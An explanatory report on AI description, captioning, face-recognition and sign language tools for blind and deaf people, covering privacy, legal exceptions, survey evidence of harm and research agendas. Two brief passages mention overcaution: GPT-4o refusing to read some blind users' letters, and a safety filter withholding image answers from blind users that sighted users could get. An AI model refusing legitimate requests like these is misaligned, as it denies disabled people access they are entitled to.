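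Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, had not heard of a plan to offer the glasses at his group's conference but said he would support it. The chief executive of Be My Eyes called face-recognising glasses "so important and powerful" for blind people. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, asked federal and state regulators to keep the feature off the market. In March three US senators demanded details from Meta in a letter published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026). They accepted that face recognition might offer real benefits to blind people but doubted that Meta would protect anyone's privacy. The company has paid $2 billion to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over facial data.

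In June, researchers found face recognition code in the app for Meta's smart glasses. Meta removed it within days of the press report (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*).

Meta had considered two versions of face recognition for its glasses. One would recognise people connected to the wearer on a Meta service, and the other would also recognise strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The goal of equal access supports the narrower version much better. Sighted people recognise friends, colleagues and some celebrities, but they cannot look at a stranger on a train and know her name, so glasses that named strangers would give the wearer information that sighted people do not have.

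The narrower version would also make fewer mistakes. Face recognition works much like ProtoSound, announcing the nearest stored face if it is close enough. Let f be the chance that a stranger wrongly matches any one stored face, and n the number of faces stored. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the stranger gets somebody else's name is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that f is 1 in 10,000 and the wearer passes 200 strangers in a day.

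| Stored faces | Chance that a stranger gets a wrong name | Strangers misnamed in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 79 |

A developer can reduce false matches by requiring a closer match, but the software will then fail to recognize more of the wearer's friends. This trade-off is less necessary with 50 stored faces, and the wearer can ask all 50 people for permission.

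Even if all 50 friends give permission, the software still has to turn a passer-by's face into a vector to find out that the passer-by is not one of them. Consent laws like those in Illinois and Europe may therefore be a problem even for a tool that only names friends. Comparing faces on the device and deleting each vector immediately would greatly reduce the risk to strangers, but they still would not have agreed to have their faces processed.

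### The user's own privacy

Photos can also expose the blind people who take them. In 2019, Gurari and others published VizWiz-Priv, a dataset of private material from photos that blind people took, such as the prescriptions and pregnancy tests mentioned earlier. They built it to help software recognise whether a picture contains private information and what its purpose is. Purpose matters because a credit card beside a tin is probably in the photo by accident, whereas a person who photographs the card itself probably wants to hear the number. Blurring both cards would protect the first person but make the app useless to the second, as blurring every face did in 2023. VisionPal's users had a similar problem when GPT-4o read some of their letters and refused to read others.

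Findlater and colleagues point out that users may feel pressure to give up privacy in return for a description. Möller described the same dilemma to Köver. With food packaging she mainly wants a correct answer, but with a letter from the bank she wants to know whether anyone else is reading it. Her question is reasonable, since journalists found that some images from the glasses had reached data workers in Kenya. Möller sees this as a problem with all AI products. She would not use the glasses to read a newspaper either, because the AI interprets and rearranges text instead of reading it word for word, and the apps that do read faithfully often cannot connect to the glasses.

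In August 2026 Meta announced a gift of 15,000 pairs of its glasses to Vision Ireland, enough for every blind and visually impaired adult the charity supports. In *Disability, Meta glasses, datasets, and MAiD* (2026), the accessibility specialist Nic Steenhout asks how anyone can govern a disability dataset that they are told doesn't exist. The question arises even if Meta never labels a picture "blind", because if most of a charity's clients use the same product, what they ask it will reveal a good deal about blind people's lives.

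### Which sounds, and whose voices

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people are affected by the same choices with sound, since developers decide which noises an alert system reports. The people who label the training recordings also influence what it reports, and Findlater and colleagues want researchers to document all these decisions, as some already do for datasets. A recogniser could also list the sounds it suppressed, so that a user could ask for a missing one, such as the hum of the heating, to be restored. Voices also raise the problem of identity. Hearing people can recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but OpenAI trained its GPT-4o model to refuse to identify people by voice. ConductAtlas records that the model refused in 98% of the cases where the company wanted it to, up from 83% in an early version.

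Several US states require everyone in a conversation to consent to an audio recording. A deaf person whose phone records conversations in a café to make sense of them might therefore need consent from everybody within range, although a hearing person can legally overhear the same conversations. Whether these laws cover captions that the phone never saves would depend on their wording and how courts interpret it.

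### Testing an "assistive use" exception

Findlater and colleagues suggest that the law could make "assistive use" exceptions to such restrictions, modelled on the rules for service animals, which are allowed almost anywhere the public is. Redmond made the same comparison in 2023. He noted that a taxi driver's dislike of dogs gives way to a blind passenger's need for a guide dog, and asked whether the public's dislike of face analysis should give way too.

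From 20 July 2026, New York's courts banned any eyewear or headwear that can record, and visitors must hand it to officers at the door. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026), the memo announcing the ban, applies it to everyone and names no exception for disability. The accompanying poster advises people with prescription lenses to bring an ordinary pair, which doesn't help a blind litigant who uses smart glasses to hear documents read aloud. The New York State Unified Court System promises disabled people full access in *Reasonable Accommodations for Court Users*, so the litigant could presumably ask for an accommodation. A judge would then have to weigh that request against a legitimate fear of secret filming.

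Deciding who qualifies for an exception is harder for smart glasses than for service dogs. The courts' general definition of disability, taken from the Americans with Disabilities Act, includes heart disease, which doesn't create a need for a camera. A stricter rule might cover only devices that a doctor has prescribed. Employment lawyers already worry that a flat ban at work could break disability law for such devices, according to UC Today's *New York's Smart Glasses Court Ban Is Just the Start*. But many blind people buy their glasses from a shop or receive them from a charity, and one of Brassington's customers uses them because he can barely read. Another user in Meta's article, a Marine veteran with quadriplegia, values them because he can take photos by voice, including one of his new baby. For him, recording is the assistive use, so an exception that covered him would have to allow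 what bystanders object to.

Checking at the door would be awkward too. In the United States, staff may ask whether a dog is required because of a disability and what task it performs, but they may not demand papers. This works because a false claim about a dog usually does little harm, and staff can remove a dog that misbehaves. Someone who lies about needing camera glasses, however, can film people who never find out. Stricter checks would catch more liars, but blind people would have to prove their disability at every pub and swimming pool, which sighted visitors never have to do. An official badge, like a disabled parking permit, would reduce the questioning but would not show what the glasses were doing.

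Companies, like wearers, could abuse an exception. Under the plan in Meta's document, blind conference-goers would have been the first users of a feature meant for everybody. An exception written for disabled people should therefore not allow companies to sell the same feature to everyone.

It would be better to base the exception on what the device can do. A court could accept, or lend, glasses that have a mode that describes and reads aloud but stores nothing, and that give a signal bystanders can both see and hear. Officers could then check the device without asking about the wearer's medical history. But much of this assistance depends on sending pictures to a company's AI or, through Be My Eyes, to a friend or volunteer. A mode that sent nothing would cut the wearer off from the person best able to catch the AI's mistakes. The court might therefore allow a connection to a professional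 interpreter bound by confidentiality, such as those at Aira, a paid service that already works through Meta's glasses.

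## A survey comparing harm from AI errors in disabled and non-disabled users

Experiments on photos and captions measure how often software is wrong, but not how often its mistakes harm people. The American Foundation for the Blind, a research and advocacy charity, asked 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally about such harm. Of these, 1,070 reported a disability or health condition and 665 did not. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives the overall results. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), published in August, looks more closely at descriptions and captions.

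### Who took part

The researchers collected answers between July and October 2025, online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Nineteen disability organisations helped shape the questions. Most of the disabled participants had no trouble seeing or hearing. They most often reported chronic illness and mental health conditions. Of the participants, 368 were blind or had low vision and 88 were deaf or hard of hearing.

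Any adult in the United States could volunteer. Applicants filled in a short form, which a researcher read to screen out bots and fraudsters, and 20 participants won $50 gift cards. Arielle Silverman, the foundation's research director, advertised the survey on Freedom Scientific's *FSCast #261* (2025), a podcast for people who use the JAWS screen reader, and asked for more non-disabled volunteers. Baguhn (2025), in *Expanding the Evidence Base*, invited the audience at an AI conference to take part.

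The sample was far from random. Four in ten participants had a master's degree or a doctorate. People who had had a bad experience may also have been more likely to volunteer, especially as Silverman promised to pass the results to technology companies. The comparison between groups would still be valid if similar people had volunteered in each, but a podcast for screen reader users and an AI conference attract different people.

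Participants answered questions only about the tools they used. Hanuschock and Silverman dropped people whose later answers showed they didn't use AI descriptions or captions after all. That left 622 users of descriptions and 842 users of captions.

### Who reported harm

The researchers asked whether an AI description or caption had ever made a mistake that hurt the person or made their life harder.

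| Users | Reported harm | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Descriptions** | | | |
| Blind and low-vision | 61 of 290 | 21% | 17% to 26% |
| Sighted, with another disability | 14 of 168 | 8% | 5% to 14% |
| Non-disabled | 15 of 164 | 9% | 6% to 15% |
| **Captions** | | | |
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing | 13 of 54 | 24% | 15% to 37% |
| Hearing, with another disability | 57 of 473 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
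| Non-disabled | 14 of 315 | 4% | 3% to 7% |

The intervals, which are not in the foundation's reports, show the range of true shares consistent with each result if the sample were random. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing people comes from only 13 people, so the true share could easily be 15% or 37%. Even 15% would be about twice the top of the range for non-disabled users.

Hanuschock and Silverman report harm from captions for 15% of hearing people with other disabilities, but 57 of 473 is 12%. They may have divided all 70 disabled people who reported such harm, including the 13 who were deaf or hard of hearing, by 473, which does give 15%. In March, Silverman and colleagues counted 91 disabled people whom a description had harmed, but the August figures add up to 75. The people dropped between the two reports may account for the difference.

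One participant photographed a tube of ointment and asked for the directions. The AI replied, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader could not read, and got information that would have caused serious mistakes if the participant hadn't checked it with a person.

Both participants found out about the AI's error, one because ointment is obviously not meant to be chewed and the other because a human reader saw the tax forms. If the AI had instead told the first participant to apply the ointment four times a day when the label gave two, the participant would probably not have noticed and would have had nothing to report. The survey therefore undercounts harm, probably most among the people least able to check the AI's answers.

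The wording is also broad. "Made their life harder" could mean a dangerous misreading or ten wasted minutes, and "ever" counts someone with one bad experience the same as someone with twenty. The percentages are shares of people, not of descriptions or captions.

### Higher ratings despite more harm

Blind people reported harm more than twice as often as non-disabled people, but disabled users as a whole were more likely to rate the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate (68%, compared with 59% of non-disabled users). This difference was barely statistically significant. Disabled users were less likely to rate captions "mostly accurate" (50%, compared with 59%) and more likely to prefer human-made captions to AI ones (67%, compared with 60%).

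Silverman offered a working hypothesis for this on the foundation's AccessWorld podcast. A wrong description is coherent and sounds confident, so a blind listener may never notice the error, whereas a wrong caption tends to contain nonsense or an obvious substitution.

The ratings are a poor test of that idea. Nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear, so their lower ratings are weak evidence of what deaf people notice. The description ratings likewise combine 290 blind and low-vision people with 168 sighted ones. Caption errors can also be fluent. One participant's captions gave the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, and another participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." A blind person may also rate descriptions more generously, because the alternative is often no description at all, while a sighted person compares the description with the picture.

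Whatever the reason, a developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that its descriptions worked best for the group that included most of the people those descriptions had harmed.

### Private papers

Tax forms and medicine labels are private as well as important. Hanuschock and Silverman's results contradict what they describe as a common assumption, that disabled people will give up privacy in return for access.

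Survey respondents who used image descriptions chose between AI and a human reader for sensitive documents. If the AI neither saved nor shared the images, 60% of both disabled and non-disabled users preferred AI. If the images went to a technology company, 17% of disabled users and 28% of non-disabled users preferred it.

In a more general question to the whole sample, 36% of disabled participants and 43% of non-disabled participants put privacy ahead of the independence and efficiency that AI offers. Disabled participants therefore gave slightly more weight to the benefits in general, but they were warier about a company receiving their papers, perhaps because they had a particular bank letter in mind. Sarah Malaier, a policy adviser at the foundation, told AccessWorld that many people probably upload such papers reluctantly because they need to read them.

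A model that ran entirely on the phone would give most of these users what they asked for. It might also make more mistakes, since even the much larger downloadable models that Garg and colleagues tested did badly on poor photos. Blind users would then have to choose between more privacy and more reliable results.

### Four possible causes

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people suffer more harm because they cannot check a description against the picture, and because they use descriptions for more serious matters. They may also use them more often and take photos that are harder to read. A rough formula shows how these causes combine:

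harm = uses × error rate × share of errors missed × damage per missed error

The product of the two middle terms is the undetected error rate. The formula ignores the time people lose on errors they catch. Blind people could do worse on any of the four terms, and asking whether harm ever happened cannot show which.

The survey does help to separate the effect of blindness from that of disability in general. Sighted people with other disabilities reported harm from descriptions about as often as non-disabled people did, so the gap is unlikely to exist just because disabled people have harder lives or are more willing to report problems. The same reasoning does not work for captions, because hearing people with other disabilities reported harm almost three times as often as non-disabled people, though both groups could listen to the speech. Some of them may rely on captions because they find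 speech hard to follow or concentrate on, and the software may wrongly transcribe the speech of others.

Just over half of the blind and low-vision users used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. People who use a tool more often have more chances to be harmed by an error. If each use carries a risk h, the chance of at least one harmful error in n uses is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that a face recogniser with n stored faces misnames a stranger, where h is the risk per stored face.

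Suppose that h is 1 in 500, that everyone has used the tool for a year, and that a daily user makes 365 requests in that time, a weekly user 52 and an occasional user 12.

| | Daily | Weekly | Less often | Predicted harm | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error in a year | 52% | 10% | 2% | | |
| Share of blind and low-vision users | 51% | 36% | 13% | 30% | 21% |
| Share of sighted users | 9% | 28% | 63% | 9% | 9% |

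The published shares for sighted users add up to 110%, so the table counts everyone who was not a daily or weekly user as occasional. If each use were equally risky for both groups, blind people would be expected to report even more harm than they did, so heavier use alone could produce the whole gap. The same calculation for captions, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per use, predicts harm for 9% of hearing users and 18% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users. The survey found 9% and 24%, and the predicted 18% is well within the uncertainty of the 24% figure.

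The difference between 21% and 9% does not show that descriptions are more than twice as dangerous for a blind person each time they use one. Heavier use might explain the difference, but that is not established either. Experienced users may learn to avoid the riskiest questions, which would lower their risk per use, and blind people may never discover some of the errors that harmed them.

The foundation could test this with the answers it already has by comparing blind daily users with sighted daily users. It would have about 150 blind users but only about 30 sighted ones, so the comparison would detect only a large difference.

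Errors may harm blind and low-vision users more because they use AI for tasks with higher stakes. Among these users, 93% had AI read text to them, compared with 60% of sighted users, and 76% used it to find out things like what is in a can. A sighted person can read a medicine label directly and may use AI descriptions mainly for videos or other people's pictures. Participants' comments support this explanation, but the researchers did not ask everyone which task had gone wrong or how much was at stake.

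**Worse inputs.** The researchers did not collect any photos. They grouped photos "taken by oneself or others" together, so the answers do not separate people who take their own pictures from people who have AI describe somebody else's. One totally blind participant complained that the app kept reporting too little light. Silverman, who has never seen a photograph, told AccessWorld that after trying several apps she still cannot reliably take pictures that AI can interpret. She was sure that poor images had caused some of the hallucinations she had encountered.

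Disabled users may give higher ratings because they catch fewer of the AI's errors, or because they compare its descriptions with having no description at all. Catching fewer errors has opposite effects on how much harm the survey records, because it makes harm more likely but also makes people less likely to trace that harm to the AI. For example, someone who feels ill after taking a wrong dose may blame the medicine.

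Even if more use and higher stakes explained the whole gap in harm, it would still be unfair. Blind people use descriptions daily, for tax forms as well as holiday photos, because they cannot read the forms as sighted people can. The right remedy depends on the cause. Tax authorities could reduce risky use by publishing forms that work with a screen reader. Better camera guidance would help with poor photos, and warnings or a quick way to reach a human reader would help with errors that users don't notice.

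### A study that could separate them

A researcher would need a record of each use, because people cannot remember months of descriptions. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), an early report on the VisionPal diaries, describes most of what such a record should contain. Each entry kept the user's photo, the AI's description, the conversation and a short survey. The same method could measure all four terms of the formula if it included sighted participants as well as blind ones. The entries would show how often people used the tool, and independent sighted judges could compare each answer with the photo. Before hearing the judges' verdict, participants could state whether they believed the answer and what they would do because of it. The judges could then rate how much damage a wrong answer would have caused.

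Diaries alone would not separate some causes, since the people who take the worst photos may also catch the fewest errors. Two experiments could separate them. In one, blind and sighted people would photograph the same set of packets, and the same model would describe all the pictures, so that any difference in accuracy came from the photos. In the other, sighted participants would hear descriptions and decide which to believe, but only half would see the pictures. Comparing the two halves would show how much seeing the picture helps. Blind participants could hear the same descriptions, to show whether their experience with such tools partly makes up for not seeing the picture.

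Waiting for real harm would take too long. If one use in 500 led to a harmful error, the 551 entries that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected would contain about one. Observing 50 would take about 25,000 uses, or 300 people using the app once a day for 12 weeks. Judging by the VisionPal diaries, wrong answers that people believe should be far more common, so a few hundred participants would be enough to count them. Researchers who saw that the AI had misread someone's dose would also have to tell that person at once, so they could not ethically wait to see whether the error caused harm.

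## The research agenda proposed since 2019 and how much of it has been done

Researchers began asking for studies of this kind in 2019, when the accessibility conference ASSETS held a workshop on AI fairness for disabled people. Findlater and colleagues wrote their paper for the workshop, and two other teams proposed broader research plans that year.

### The Microsoft roadmap

In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a team at Microsoft Research proposed four steps:

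1. Work out how AI systems might fail disabled people.
2. Test those suspicions, and find out whether existing ways of reducing bias help.
3. Build benchmark datasets, and deal with the ethics of collecting data from vulnerable groups.
4. Devise new models, new ways of reducing bias and new measures of error where the old ones fall short.

Guo and colleagues attempted only the first step, suggesting whom each common type of AI might fail. For instance, a face recogniser might miss a blind person who doesn't hold their face at the expected angle, and a self-driving car might misjudge the speed of a wheelchair. An ordinary group test can check guesses like these. But they also warned that the usual error measures may not capture the experience of people who cannot verify the output, such as a profoundly deaf person reading captions.

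Researchers have since done much of the second step for sensory tools, testing CLIP, GPT-4.1 and others on blind people's photos, though not yet the strongest models of late 2026. For the third step, ORBIT and VIABench have joined VizWiz. The fourth has gone less well, especially for measures of error. VizWiz, VIABench and the Copenhagen tests all report how often a model is right, but not what share of its mistakes a blind person would catch, so nobody can calculate the undetected error rate from a benchmark score.

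### Explanations, labels and privacy

Findlater and colleagues asked for explanations that disabled people can use, but Choudhury's literature search found that there are still few. Training models for individual users has progressed further, though phones still don't let users inspect the sounds they record.

Their proposal on labels built on "Datasheets for Datasets", a form for recording how a dataset was made. They wanted researchers to study every later decision as well, including who chose the labels, who applied them and how the system presents its output. Kamikubo (2024), in *Including Disability in Datasets and AI Development*, found that many datasets collected from disabled people still recorded nothing about their age, gender, race or education.

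The research agenda also called for guidelines that balance privacy against fairness. Companies, legislators and courts have instead written separate rules, such as the New York courts' ban on recording glasses.

### Who decides that a tool is ready

The other 2019 plan came from the Rochester group behind the ACE caption measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research*, Kafle, Glasser and colleagues (2019) called for more speech from deaf people in training data and better measures than word error rate. Speech recognisers still do badly on some deaf voices, and when Thompson and colleagues tested the group's newer measure in 2026, it scored automatic captions more favourably than viewers did.

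The group had also noticed that when software captioned a conversation with a deaf person, hearing people spoke louder and faster than usual and pronounced words in non-standard ways. Recordings of ordinary conversation may therefore be a poor test of captions for these conversations, and caption studies since then have mostly used television or people reading aloud.

Kafle and colleagues worried most about the release of speech and signing software. It fails in unpredictable ways, outsiders can rarely inspect it, and a manager may see it as a cheap replacement for an interpreter. In 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters warned against using signing avatars (animated figures) for live interaction or in emergencies and hospitals. They accepted avatars for fixed, pre-recorded information, such as where to queue in a hotel or station, if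 deaf people had advised on the signing.

The Rochester group was then a month from submitting a paper on animated signing. The group added a page about the warning and explained that a person, probably a deaf signer, would write each script and correct the animation.

Canada sets a pass mark for television captions, but standards set by anyone other than the seller are rare. Companies that sell photo description and sound alert tools usually decide for themselves what is good enough.

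### Supplying data without making decisions

Kamikubo's University of Maryland dissertation reviews 137 datasets collected from disabled and older people between 1984 and 2020. The median dataset had 20 contributors, and the most common number was three. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people contributed to 44 datasets and blind or low-vision people to 11, most of which the researchers had not shared. None came from deafblind people, although by one estimate there are up to 2.4 million of them in the United States. Many deafblind people can use neither a spoken description nor an ordinary caption, so tools built from these datasets may not help them.

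Kamikubo also describes how little say contributors have. In one project, software told blind contributors when their data failed a quality or privacy check and asked them to try again. The researchers, not the contributors, searched the material for personal information. Kamikubo therefore worked with blind people on AccessShare, a web page that lists a contributor's photos with text descriptions for them to review before deciding whether to share the photos. This gives the decision to the right person, but the descriptions can be wrong. If one omits a bank letter in the background, the contributor may share a photo they would have withheld.

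Blind people who want to build or test models also have trouble with the tools. Labelling a photo usually means looking at it and perhaps drawing a box around an object. Developers often work in notebooks, which combine code with its results, and follow a model's training on plots displayed as images. A screen reader can read the code, but if a plot has no text description, it may say only that there is an image. Some of this is easy to fix, because software can print the numbers behind a plot as a table.

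Labelling is harder to make accessible, but blind people can decide what a label should contain, as they did in the survey behind Garg and colleagues' grocery labels. Similarly, in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), people who stutter helped write the rules for labelling recordings of stuttering.

### Why product teams leave it to someone else

*Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 25 people who work on AI products at one large technology company. The six researchers do not name the company, but all of them worked there and five list Google as their affiliation.

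The company reviewed products under two sets of rules. Its accessibility rules were very detailed but mostly covered traditional screens and apps. Its newer rules on responsible AI were more general, and reviewers applied them mainly to race, gender and sometimes age or nationality. One safety analyst said that "we never focused on disability". An app that describes a medicine label incorrectly could pass both reviews, because its buttons work and the description isn't offensive.

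The two aims sometimes conflicted. One team wanted to let blind people ask questions about images, but a safety filter blocked pornography and other material that sighted users of the same product could see. A safety analyst thought the team should go against the policy, for much the same reason that Be My Eyes had objected to blurred faces.

Data about disabled people was scarce, and staff sometimes discarded it. One data scientist found unintelligible speech in a dataset, and a colleague said it probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for handling the recordings, so the data scientist left them out.

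One team aimed for 10% of the participants in its user studies to be disabled, or two people in a study of 20. If one in ten disabled participants were blind (an invented figure), a study of that size would have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of including any blind person. Another researcher wanted to study employees who used assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team moved on without doing the study.

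Responsibility was also unclear. A manager compared one accessibility problem to a "hot potato" passed between the hardware and software teams. She did her product's accessibility work informally for about six months before her program manager thought there might be money for it. Other staff tested models as volunteers, and reorganisations and layoffs removed some of the experts they had relied on.

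Moharana and colleagues studied only one company and usually spoke to one person per team. People frustrated by the subject may have been more willing to take part, and one said she had signed up to make clear that the company had to do better. The interviews therefore can't show how common these failures are, but they show how a company that wants to include disabled people can still fail to do so.

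### Sign language AI and the people it is for

The gap between builders and users is widest in sign language AI. Sign languages are full languages with their own grammar, which signers express with the face and body as well as the hands. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) estimates that there are more than 200 sign languages, used by 70 million people in total.

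*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on software that takes signing as its input. All five researchers are deaf or hard of hearing. They found that 64 of the papers mainly aimed to remove communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. They agree that these barriers exist, but object that the field mostly treats signing as something to convert into a spoken language and neglects tools for studying or supporting sign languages themselves.

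They also counted who had signed in the 43 public datasets that the papers used. The published categories add up to 42.

| Signers | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Deaf and hard-of-hearing people only | 16 |
| Interpreters only | 3 |
| A mixture | 11 |
| Not stated | 12 |

Of the 60 papers on continuous signing, as opposed to single signs, 41 used the three interpreter datasets, all taken from broadcasts. Most interpreters are hearing, and they sign under time pressure while listening to someone else, so they don't sign as deaf people do among themselves. A model trained on these datasets may work better on interpreters' signing than on deaf people's, and deaf people would then have to sign more like interpreters. Researchers keep using the datasets because they are large and already labelled, and because they need scores on them to compare new work with older work.

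About half of the papers relied on glosses, which are written words that stand for signs. One popular dataset uses the gloss PRESENT for two different signs, one meaning a gift and the other meaning the present time. It also has two glosses, DORM and DORMITORY, for what Desai and colleagues say is one sign, so a model can recognise that sign and still be marked wrong. Many systems translate signing into glosses and then the glosses into English. If the glosses leave out raised eyebrows, which can turn a statement into a question in American Sign Language (ASL), the second stage cannot recover the question.

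Desai and colleagues want Deaf researchers to lead the field. In their experience, teams often invite a Deaf colleague only after settling the idea, or even as late as writing up the results. They caution that Deaf leaders can also be tokens, or speak mainly for educated people like themselves. Two of them had worked on a dataset that asked contributors to copy a model signer, which may have excluded the contributors' own versions of signs. Their review covers papers rather than users, so it cannot show how many deaf people would welcome a translation tool.

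In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder (2025) recounts meeting a deaf academic who hoped that AI might free deaf people from interpreters, who are often hard to book and who overhear private conversations. De Meulder fears that governments will use such hopes as a reason to stop paying for interpreters, leaving people with less education or poorer technology worse off. Anecdotal reports from Europe suggest that services already direct some young deaf adults to speech-to-text apps when their interpreting hours run out.

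The funding had not changed much by January 2025, when British universities announced SignGPT, an £8.45 million project to translate between British Sign Language and English. All its principal investigators were hearing, and its data included interpreted signing. De Meulder writes that "co-creation" with deaf people often amounts to user tests or data collection.

The technology changed more. In August 2026 Google released SL2T, a sign-language-to-text model, on its Pixel 11 phones. It began with ASL and English, and users can sign a message or a web search instead of typing. According to 凤凰网's *手语人工智能首次进入消费级* (2026), a Chinese news report, it is the first sign language AI in a consumer product. The report also says Google trained it without glosses on 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages. Notebookcheck reports that the phone sends Google the positions of points on the body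 but not the video.

Yuan (2026), a Google product manager, writes that the tool analyses facial expressions and accepts one-handed signing. Desai and colleagues had complained that existing systems neglected the face and could fail people who were holding something, so Google has addressed several of their technical criticisms. It is less clear whether it has addressed their criticism about leadership. Yuan describes the feature as "developed in partnership with the Deaf community", which could mean anything from Deaf managers setting its goals to Deaf testers trying it out. The number of hours also doesn't show whose signing the model learned from. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026), a survey published in October, reports that much of the field's large-scale data still comes from broadcast interpreters.

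When sign is translated to text, the signer knows what they meant and, if they read English well, can check the text before sending it. Most sensory assistive AI doesn't allow this kind of check. A deaf person watching an avatar sign a spoken announcement can't check the translation this way, which is a good reason to be stricter about avatars. Avatars are also still hard to make. *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*, an Apple study with Findlater among its researchers, notes that current systems often fail users because they translate grammar poorly and leave out facial cues.

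The limits on using AI signing have hardly changed since 2018. The October survey accepts it for low-risk uses such as transport announcements if deaf experts check the quality. Google's own tool is also limited to low-stakes uses, according to the headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. De Meulder doubts that such limits last. For example, deaf people objected to video interpreting in hospitals, but health providers now consider it acceptable in some situations.

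### The cost of collecting more data

Collecting more data from disabled people also puts them at risk, because it is easier to identify someone in a small group. Suppose that a dataset removes names but gives each person's sex, ten-year age band (one of eight) and district (one of 20), which makes 320 combinations. In a city of a million people, each combination describes about 3,000 residents. If 200 of those residents have a rare eye condition, and they are spread evenly, the chance that one of them shares a combination with none of the other 199 is

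(1 − 1/320)¹⁹⁹ = 54%

More than half of them could therefore be identified by anyone who knew those three facts and the diagnosis. Leaving the facts out protects them, but then nobody can tell whether the dataset includes, for example, older women. Signers are even harder to protect, because blurring the face would remove part of the grammar. Sending only body points helps, but as Guo and colleagues mention, software can identify people by their walk, so a distinctive way of signing might also identify someone.

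Researchers can also ask only so much of a small community. Desai and colleagues note that sign language projects far outnumber the Deaf researchers available to join them, and that those who decline may feel they are harming their community. Tang and colleagues add that having users train a system for themselves can shift the work of fixing the general system onto disabled people. Some users took 30 photos of each bag of crisps for this kind of training.

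Sharing existing data would spare people from supplying it again, but would expose it to more strangers. Controlled access is a possible compromise. Kamikubo asked blind people about several levels of access, from open to authorised, and found that their comfort varied widely with the context, so a single consent form covering every later use is unlikely to suit everyone.

### Waiting for better general models

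A developer might argue that none of this work is necessary because general models are improving quickly and will soon handle these cases without special data. There is some evidence for this, as GPT-4.1 already identified nearly every product in good-quality photos taken by blind people.

More training data did not close the gap in CLIP's performance between ordinary and assistive objects. Sign language is a harder case for relying on general improvement, since it lagged behind during rapid progress in speech and text, and Google's model needed a huge collection of signing. General improvement is therefore most likely to help where disabled people's needs resemble everyone else's, as in reading a clear label. It will probably help less with white canes, deaf speech and Braille.

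Even if the developer is right about training, somebody still has to test the result on disabled people's own photos, speech and signing. Testing takes much less data. To measure an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456 examples

The test examples should come from many people, because one person's photos tend to resemble each other, and each subgroup the tester wants to examine needs a few hundred of its own. The examples should also stay private, or developers may train on them. An independent body could hold them and run companies' models on its own computers, so that the contributors' photos would stay there and the companies would see only the scores.
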